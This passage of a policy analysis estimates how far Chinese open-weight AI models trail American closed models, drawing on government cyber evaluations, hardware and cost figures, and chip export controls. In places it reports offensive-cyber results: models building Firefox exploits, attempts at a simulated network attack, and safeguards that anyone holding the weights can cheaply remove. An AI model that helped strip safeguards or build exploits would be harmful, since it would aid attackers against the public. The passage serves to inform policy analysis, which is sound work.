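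AISI also ran a longer test called The Last Ones, in which a model tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this result weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether a model gets stuck because the next step is too hard or because the model can't sustain a long plan.

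In its internal tests of models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the lag on cyber tasks seems to have shrunk. But AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its results. The results also don't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with earlier models.

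President Trump's AI Action Plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, to evaluate the leading Chinese models. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI put capability and difficulty on a single scale, as the Rosetta Stone paper did, but it used results on individual tasks instead of whole tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

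DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on mathematics and science questions but much worse elsewhere. It scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, and 46% to 79% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that the model was running properly.

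Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months. Yet GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored nearly the same on most of the tests they both took, including 42% and 44% on PortBench. Part of the difference in lag may come from the choice of tests, since the July report leaves out ARC-AGI-2 and adds a test of writing software exploits. Major closed models also come out months apart, so a small change in an open-weight model's score can change the measured lag by months.

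In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that some benchmark results seemed to put K3 level with American models one to seven weeks old. But the UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment found that K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious kind of exploit, in 41 tasks, while the most capable American models did so in 20 on average. In The Last Ones, K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for those American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

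### Why the same model has several lags

GLM-5.2's lag behind closed models depends greatly on the test. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) gives its lag on AISI's short tasks as 4.3 months. The other figures in this table come from the release dates of GLM-5.2 and the closed models it matched.

| Tests | Closed model with similar results | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
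| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's tests overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The LessWrong analysis compared open-weight and closed models on 17 tests and found that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Private tests are harder to tune a model for, and their questions are less likely to leak into training data. Epoch AI also thinks its estimates of the lag may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

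The private tests may exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may not set them up properly. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which could have raised its models' scores. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold by luck. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers, and still found an eight-month lag.

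The measured lag can differ widely even between related skills. Z.ai's figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a test of finding software vulnerabilities (84.5% to 83.8%) but well behind it on a test of exploiting them (54.4% to 78.0%).

The choice of tests also affects the apparent trend. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at nearly 10 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. The LessWrong analysis found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Doubleword's *Prediction* reports a nearly constant average of just under 5 months. Within that average, the coding lag fell from 15 months to 1 or 2, while the lag on most other tests grew moderately.

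Such trends are fragile because a model's measured lag can depend on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V3 is level with Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months older. In Epoch AI's data from October 2025, V3 scores 132, above Claude 3 Opus at 127 and level with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that was three months older. A trend in the lag that starts with V3 could therefore fall steeply on one index and stay flat on the other.

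### Test scores and practical use

Nobody has a good measure of the lag in practical use. The LessWrong researchers speculate that it is longer than even the lag measured in private tests, because large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. One commenter on their analysis finds closed models clearly better at working for a long time without supervision, but sometimes prefers a small open-weight model for programming because it makes the user follow the code closely.

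Open-weight models may also be catching up in practical use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If they are right, open-weight models have become good enough for much of this work, an important change even if the average lag has not fallen.

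An attacker may get more help from the best open-weight model than from a stronger closed model that refuses their requests. CAISI and AISI tested the capabilities of closed American models with some of their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have those safeguards on. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten exploit-writing tasks in CAISI's test of its safeguards, and anyone who runs the model themselves can remove its remaining safeguards.

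A long lag also doesn't make an open-weight model harmless. GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI reports that the model could still build working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

### Mozilla's estimate and the nine-month figure

In November 2026 several news stories suggested that Chinese developers were falling further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It argued that tighter chip restrictions and better defences against distillation could increase the lag to "an estimated nine months". The article names no study for the nine-month figure, which is best read as a projection.

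The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes delays rather than test results. Z.ai was behind schedule with its next flagship model, and Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. Such delays would increase the lag if closed models kept improving.

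In announcing its *State of Open Source AI* report, Mozilla says open models are only 3% behind the best closed ones in performance, but it gives no lag in months, which makes the figure hard to compare with the other estimates. Converting 3% into months requires knowing how quickly scores on the same tests were rising. If many models are close to the maximum score, a 3% gap might represent a lot of progress.

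Tom's Hardware also compares scores on the Artificial Analysis index, where the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. This 18-point gap is twice the nine-point gap that yaroslavvb found in June. But Artificial Analysis changed the index more than once in between, and Chinese models do slightly worse on some of the added tests, according to the article. Determining whether the gap grew would require comparing the June and November models on the same version of the index.

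### Closed models that nobody outside can test

A company may have a model for months before releasing it, or may never release it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, and Epoch AI's data include both dates. The lag for an open-weight model that matched o3 would be four months longer if measured from the announcement rather than the release. The same data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as an unreleased system with no ECI score.

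Epoch AI says its estimates may understate the true gap because leading companies don't always release their most capable models. This is a bigger problem for a government that wants to know how long it has before a dangerous capability spreads. If a developer discovers the capability in an internal model, the time to prepare defences starts then, but the publicly measured lag starts only when the developer releases a model with that capability.

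A company can launch a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The planned gap was less than two weeks, but a Chinese company could keep a model closed for much longer. China's best model would then trail the frontier by less time than the best model that anyone can download.

### Whether the pauses of 2026 narrowed the gap

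OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were "forging ahead" as some American companies delayed models over security risks.

The available data can't show whether the gap narrowed. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 matched closed models from spring 2026 or earlier, before OpenAI's August pause. The pause could shorten the measured lag only once open-weight models reach levels that it kept closed models from reaching sooner. The gap in scores would change sooner, but the June and November scores on the Artificial Analysis index can't be compared because of changes to the index.

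Even with consistent tests, a two-week effect would be very hard to detect. The confidence interval for Epoch AI's first estimate was about four months wide. Chinese companies also had their own delays that autumn, so a change in the gap could have had several causes.

The measured gap can also shrink when a company keeps its best model to itself. The public frontier stops rising and open-weight models appear to catch up, but the real gap may not have changed because the company still has the better model.

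ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that delaying American releases could preserve the American lead, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. For example, if learning from American models gives Chinese companies six months of progress, holding every American model back for an extra six months would take away roughly that much help, and the balance might hardly change. Nobody has yet tested this argument against data from a long delay.

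### When the leaders stop

All these lags come from a period when the leaders kept improving. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. China would catch up six and a half months after an American halt only if Chinese developers kept improving at the same speed.

The lag in months would be a poor warning sign that open-weight models are catching up. Suppose closed models gain one point a month and stop at 100, with open-weight models following six months and six points behind. Three months after the halt, the best open-weight model has 97 points. Closed models reached that score three months before the halt, so the lag is still six months, although the score gap has halved. The lag stays at six months until the open-weight models catch up, so a government that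 watched only the lag would not see its lead shrinking.

Followers might slow down instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't slow down will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes this argument and reports that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough. Amodei treats the lead as time the leader can use, but how much time that is depends on what the followers do when the leader is no longer advancing ahead of them.

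tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore want researchers to estimate what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with domestic chips, people and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips, distillation and stolen secrets. A measured lag combines all of these, so it can't show how much a follower relies on the leader, which matters a great deal in Gan's model of a halt.

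ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers closely. It calls this advantage "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Drafting includes distillation and the use of methods that American companies have already shown to work.

The longer figure describes a world in which China had never been able to follow closely, so it doesn't forecast how long China would take to catch up after a halt. A halt would leave existing American models in place, and Chinese developers could keep learning from them until they approached the frontier as it stood at the halt, unless the United States also cut off access.

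How far open-weight models trail the frontier also depends on whether companies keep publishing them. Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba, whose Qwen models have been among the most important open-weight releases, has kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed. If other Chinese companies do the same, small outsiders could fall further behind even as China's best models catch up.

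## The hardware needed to run a downloaded model

An open-weight model helps an outsider only if they have the hardware to run it. Barnett compares the 10,000 or 100,000 chips used to train a model with the few needed to run it, which suggests that most outsiders could get the hardware. Those few chips mainly need to have enough memory.

To produce one token, a model does about two operations for each parameter it uses. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so a token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do the arithmetic for almost 2,000 tokens a second, but K3 needs about twenty times as much memory as an H100 has.

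### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

The memory a model takes up is its number of parameters multiplied by the size of each. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a common precision in training, K3 would need 5.6 TB. At 4 bits it needs 1.4 TB. Users often convert a model to a lower precision after downloading it, which is called quantisation and usually reduces quality somewhat. K3's users don't have to, because Moonshot AI published the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*. The card adds that the company also used this format in the later stages of training so that the model could adapt to the rounding.

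The true figure is slightly above 1.4 TB because MXFP4 adds a one-byte scaling factor to every block of 32 parameters, so each block occupies 17 bytes instead of 16, as *Tied Trit-Planes* (2026) describes. That brings K3 to about 1.49 TB. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out AI chips, gives a figure of 1.56 TB, probably because some parts of the model use a higher precision.

AI chips usually come in servers of eight. The table uses Thunder Compute's figure and counts only the weights.

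| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Memory per server of eight | Servers needed for K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 80 GB | 0.64 TB | 3 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1.13 TB | 2 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 2.30 TB | 1 |

The three H100 servers contain 24 chips, which would have cost about $750,000 at the 2025 prices used earlier for the outsider with sixteen chips. The 10²⁶ FLOP training run in the opening section took 29,000 H100s, about 1,200 times as many. The H100 and H200 do have a disadvantage, which is that they have to convert MXFP4 weights as they run. According to Thunder Compute, only newer chips, such as the B300, can calculate directly in that format.

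The servers also need memory for the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has read or written so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Two H200 servers would have about 700 GB left for this after loading K3. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* describes a type of attention in K3 that needs a smaller cache. Long sessions can still fill the chips' memory, and the operator then has to move some of the cache to slower memory or disks.

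K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which selects 16 of its 896 groups of parameters, or experts, for each token, so someone without enough memory can keep the weights on a disk and load only the parts each token needs. Those parts still take up about 55 GB. A fast consumer drive reads about 7 GB a second, so loading them all from disk would take about eight seconds per token. At that rate, a 20,000-token answer, an ordinary length for a reasoning model, would take almost two days. Keeping the most frequently used parameters in memory would shorten this, but a person with one desktop computer would still get very little work out of K3.

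A user who doesn't own AI chips could rent the hardware or pay someone else to run the model. Almost any cloud provider can sell access to an open-weight model, as Hindustan Times points out. But the provider could monitor users or refuse to serve them, which isn't possible when they run the model on their own machines.

### What fits on one graphics card

Many people own gaming graphics cards, which governments would find much harder to track than AI servers. In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how long frontier performance takes to become available on one such card. Its reference card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory.

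Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that would fit, allowing about 2 GiB for software and 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token text (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB). At 4 bits per parameter plus a small overhead, the remaining memory holds a model of about 40 billion parameters. For the earlier RTX 4090, with 24 GB, the limit was about 28 billion. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best open-weight models within these limits and another to the best models of any kind, and averaged the distance between the lines.

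| Measure | Average lag on one card |
| --- | --- |
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in December 2024. Less than eight months later, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters that scored 53.

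Epoch AI warns that the lag may be longer in practical use, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The long lag on LM Arena, which has no fixed set of questions, fits this explanation. But small models were also improving faster on LM Arena, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models.

The 8,000-token limit also favors the small models. With 20,000 tokens, the cache of a similar model would take about 15 GiB, and the largest model that fits would shrink from about 40 billion parameters to 25 billion. Newer designs may have eased this problem. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) reports that Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B can handle 262,000 tokens and generate 112 tokens a second on an RTX 3090, an older 24 GB card that costs about $800 used. The blog is a weak source, but anyone who owns the card can easily check the claim.

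### Whether larger open models break the trend

Epoch AI has not updated its measurement of the lag on consumer cards, though the list of its work on open-weight models includes research from October 2026. The best open-weight models have become far too large for these cards. Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters in mid-2024, and K3 had seven times as many two years later. Memory grew by only a third between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090. K3 has about 70 times as many parameters as the RTX 5090 can hold.

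This growth doesn't break the trend by itself, because Epoch AI tracked the best model that fits on a card, whatever the size of the best model overall. The trend would break if small models started to improve more slowly than frontier models. That could happen if developers get more of their gains from mixture-of-experts designs with very many parameters, which save computation but not the memory that graphics cards are short of.

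The limited evidence from 2026 suggests that small models are still improving quickly. In Willison's August report, mentioned earlier, Qwen 3.8 27B scored within a point of a model with more than 60 times as many parameters. Intelligibberish reports that the earlier Qwen 3.6 27B scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. Neither result measures a lag. OpenAI had also stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified by then, partly because some of its problems had appeared in models' training data.

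Ahmad Osman, a practitioner, expects a longer delay than Epoch AI's trend implies. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), he predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from March 2026 on the Artificial Analysis index, so models running on the card would be more than a year and a half behind the frontier. Osman called his forecast conservative, so it is weak evidence of a slowdown.

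Even if the trend has held, a downloader with few resources faces two delays. They can get the best open-weight model within months of its closed equivalent, but to run it at a useful speed they have to buy a server for hundreds of thousands of dollars or rent one. To run an equally capable model on a home graphics card, they have to wait for someone to train a much smaller one.

### What a task costs

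The list price of tokens is the simplest measure of how much work a user can get from a given amount of money or hardware. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026. But these medians cover different models, and a recent reasoning model may need many more tokens for the same task.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided both problems by calculating the cost of running whole benchmarks. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. The 5- to 10-fold yearly fall mentioned earlier comes from this work and applies to the models that offered the best combinations of price and performance. The cost fell much faster for higher levels of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year in the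 highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Some of this came from competition between companies and some from cheaper hardware. The lower figure for open-weight models, threefold a year, excludes most of both effects, because it adjusts for hardware prices and because many companies can host these models, which keeps profit margins low. This rate is the most relevant one for an outsider who can't buy new chips. Each year, they could do about three times as many tasks of a given difficulty on the same servers as the year before, as long as developers somewhere keep releasing more efficient models.

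Over the same period, the cost of running a benchmark on the best model of the day rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as older capabilities became cheaper to use. These figures exclude the cost of training. Newer frontier models were often larger and wrote out more reasoning before they answered. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the progress over time was associated with higher spending per question.

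Open-weight models show the same pattern. In July 2026 Hindustan Times reported the average cost of a task in Artificial Analysis's tests:

| Model | Average cost per task |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's most capable model | $0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.95 |
| Claude Fable | $2.75 |

K3 cost about a third as much as Fable but 24 times as much as DeepSeek's model. The three models are not equally capable, so their prices don't show what a fixed level of performance costs. The prices also include each company's profit margin, and hosts that compete with the developer can charge less. For example, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its smaller V4 Flash, while the cheapest other host charged $0.18.

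It's unclear whether the cost of a task kept falling in 2026. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated the quality-adjusted trend since April 2025, but its range runs from a large fall to a large rise. Its token counts all date from July or August 2026, and two thirds of the observations apply them to earlier months, so the data can't be used to tell whether models came to use fewer tokens per task over that time.

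### Why the number of chips still matters

The hardware that holds one copy of the weights can serve many users. Chips read the parameters from memory to generate a token, and one read can help produce answers for hundreds of people. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. On a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, output grows with the number of simultaneous users up to roughly 870. Beyond that, the chips have no spare computing capacity, and each extra user slows everyone down.

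After adjusting its model to match real tests, Epoch AI estimates that the rack produces about 400,000 tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. That would serve about 11,000 people at 35 tokens a second each, so an organisation with one rack could run a sizeable chatbot service.

Agents need much more hardware because they work with long documents, large programs and records of their own earlier steps. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could together have produced 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input. That is about 147 tokens a second per chip, or four agents at 35 tokens a second. On these figures:

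- a server with eight chips could run about 30 agents
- 1,000 agents would need about 240 chips
- a million agents would need about 240,000 chips, or 7% of those in the estimate.

These numbers are rough. A small server would be less efficient than a full rack, and K3 is much larger than K2.6. But the estimate assumes the chips reprocess the whole input for every 1,000 tokens of output. SemiAnalysis describes how operators can store and reuse the results of earlier steps, which would let the same chips run more agents.

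The hardware chokepoints therefore still limit how many copies outsiders can use, long after they stop limiting who can own the weights. A company that wants millions of customers needs data centres, as does a government that wants a huge automated workforce. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres hold the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, about 70,000 times the three servers that could hold K3. Controls on fast memory could be particularly effective against large groups of agents, since Epoch AI finds that memory speed is the main constraint when the input is long.

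This limit would constrain a rival state much less than a small group. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. It could run well over 100,000 such agents if a GB200 is worth two and a half H100s and Huawei's chips ran the model as efficiently as Nvidia's. Huawei's chips would probably be less efficient, but even a tenth as many agents would be a large research staff.

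The limit also loosens over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. But outsiders have to compete for this capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, though it called the demand figures highly uncertain. It forecast 3.4-fold growth in supply and expected a shortage to raise the price of frontier models.

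### Harms that need only a few copies

Restricting the number of chips does little to prevent a harm that takes one person and one server. Someone who wants help making a biological weapon needs only enough compute to answer their own questions. The Firefox exploits that Epoch AI produced with GLM-5.3 cost about $1,000 each, and a criminal can use a working exploit against many computers without running the model again. Anyone who has a model's weights can also modify the model, including its safeguards, for a small fraction of what it cost to train.

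A small group can sometimes make up for a weaker model by trying repeatedly. K3 completed the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If attempts are independent and each has a one-in-ten chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. One server could run them one after another. Against a real company, failed attempts might alert the defenders, so the odds would probably be worse.

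Such harms have not yet shown up among the general public. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 detected no increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident, although Z.ai and Moonshot both released strong open-weight models that summer. The polls cover only a few months, and asking individuals is a poor way to detect attacks on companies or a few very serious attacks.

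For some dangers, nobody knows how many copies of a model would have to run. Barnett considers models whose abilities become dangerous only when they spend a great deal of computation on each problem. If that requires a big cluster, governments may already be monitoring the cluster. He is more worried about a model that can automate AI research, because its users could make rapid algorithmic progress just by running it. Small outsiders could speed up catch-up progress themselves if a few dozen agents on one server were enough to find better training methods. If it takes hundreds of thousands of agents, only states and large companies could do this, and chip controls would still slow them down.

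## Chinese developers under chip controls and limits on distillation

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Since then, training has become much cheaper, and Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models. Their record is the closest thing to a real test of whether restricting a rival's chips still holds it back as methods improve, but people have drawn opposite conclusions from it, including two companies with a commercial interest in the answer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said after DeepSeek's success in early 2025 that the controls had failed. Anthropic argues that a shortage of compute does hold Chinese developers back, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes and copying American models.

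### An experiment without a control group

A proper experiment would compare two similar countries, one under controls and one not, with a reliable count of the chips in each. It would also keep the controls the same throughout. No country resembles China closely enough to show what its developers would have done with free access to American chips, and the controls changed repeatedly:

| Date | Change |
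| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | First controls on selling advanced AI chips to China and on helping it make them |
| October 2023 | Wider controls, which also cover chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first ones |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2026 | Conditions for licensing some chip sales to China |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting out chips in other countries to Chinese companies |

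The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the chip controls and presents its 2023 rules as reinforcing those of 2022. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) sets out the memory rule. BIS later eased some restrictions. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions to affiliates of companies already listed, then suspended the extension until November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). The January 2026 conditions in the Federal Register let a company ship up to half as much of a product to China and Macau as it sells for use in the United States.

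Researchers have to guess how much compute China would have had without chip controls. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites public reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. On these figures, most of the gap in compute comes from lower spending. If catch-up progress is 10-fold a year, the higher price alone delays a Chinese developer by about two and a half months (ln 1.6 / ln 10 years). The full effect of the controls is probably larger, because companies may also spend less when they can't buy the chips they want.

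### DeepSeek's cheap training run

People who argue that better methods can defeat chip controls usually cite DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 30.84 million on the more powerful H100, as Josephson notes, or 11 times as many. If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, V3's run used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the estimate for R1 in the opening section.

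The famous $6 million figure is roughly what those hours would cost at a rental price of $2 each. It covers only the one successful run, and leaves out the earlier research and failed experiments, salaries, data collection, and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. These omitted costs are large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, and that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) spend much more on experiments than on final runs. An outsider could perhaps repeat DeepSeek's run for $6 million, but only if they already had its recipe.

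Comparing final training runs is still a fair way to judge efficiency, and V3 does well by that measure. Its advantage over other American companies is less clear than its advantage over Meta, though, because many people consider Meta's Llama 3.1 405B inefficient. Epoch AI compares R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with about 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, but calls the o1 figure a speculative guess.

V3 is weaker evidence about the controls themselves. Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market under the 2022 rules, and it computed about as fast as an H100 but had slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek therefore trained on roughly full-speed chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The case shows that a developer with a modest number of good chips could get close to the frontier, but not what happens to a developer who can't get good chips at all. Josephson adds that DeepSeek's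 most valuable methods work best at large scale, so controls that kept clusters small would have made those methods less useful.

### How American chips reach Chinese developers

According to 80,000 Hours, American companies make about 50 times as much AI computing power as Chinese companies, but the United States has only about 16 times as much as China. Foreign chips account for much of the difference. By the end of 2027, American chips will provide about two thirds of Chinese AI compute.

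Chinese companies bought some of these chips legally. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, although Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect domestic chipmakers. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, normally used for games and design, because these fall just under the limits. Smugglers supplied other chips. One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth, about the price of 5,000 H100s in 2025. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

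Renting was the largest channel through which Chinese companies got access to restricted chips. Until November 2026 the rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to these companies but did not stop them from using the same chips in someone else's data centre. Tencent had a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance used a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented compute was in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the trained model.

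Enforcement had gaps even where a rule existed. In guidance issued in May, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operated. But it exempted legitimate data-centre operators from having to stop certain activities already under way.

Rented and smuggled chips make it hard to count the chips China uses. A count by location assigns a chip in Malaysia to Malaysia even if a Chinese developer is renting it, and nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips. So anyone who says that Chinese developers kept up despite the controls has to explain how much compute the controls took away from them.

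### The rule against renting

In November 2026 the United States moved to close the largest channel, remote access. BIS (2026) says its new rule is meant to stop companies from using it to get around the limits on physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together, and access through an intermediary also counts. The rule can also cover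 chips already in place if the operator starts using them for such a customer. Most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences for advanced chips.

The limit is low compared with a frontier cluster, but a company could still do a lot below it. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would repeat V3's final run in about five months. If training requirements keep falling 10-fold a year, then a year from now the same 750 chips will be able to do what would take 7,500 today. BIS would have to keep lowering the limit to keep the rule equally strict.

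Some effects came quickly. Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries, and Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times that cites the Financial Times and The Information. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported that the region now had spare computing capacity. Moonshot has looked for compute in Europe instead, but the rule applies there too. Existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, which BIS will decide on case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The full effect will therefore appear in 2027 at the earliest.

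### What delayed Z.ai's next model

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. One anonymous source told Reuters that the delay so far is partly due to American companies' increasingly effective defences against distillation. The source expects the chip rule to delay the release further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, instead blames the missed date on reduced access to chips. The timing supports the source's account, since the chip rule took effect only in November.

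The chip rule is a greater risk for Moonshot, which prefers to rent its training compute abroad. One unnamed person who knows its operations told Reuters that data centres in China couldn't make up for the lost overseas compute, and forecast much longer gaps between major releases. If the forecast is right, one of China's best developers still depends on compute that the rule can cut off, despite better methods.

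Better methods may still reduce the effect of these restrictions. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters.

### Whether Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's

DeepSeek is moving from Nvidia's chips and software to Huawei's, and Z.ai has also worked with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Tom's Hardware compares the coming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin:

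| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per second at low precision | 2 quadrillion | 35 to 50 quadrillion |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory speed | 4 TB/s | 19 to 22 TB/s |

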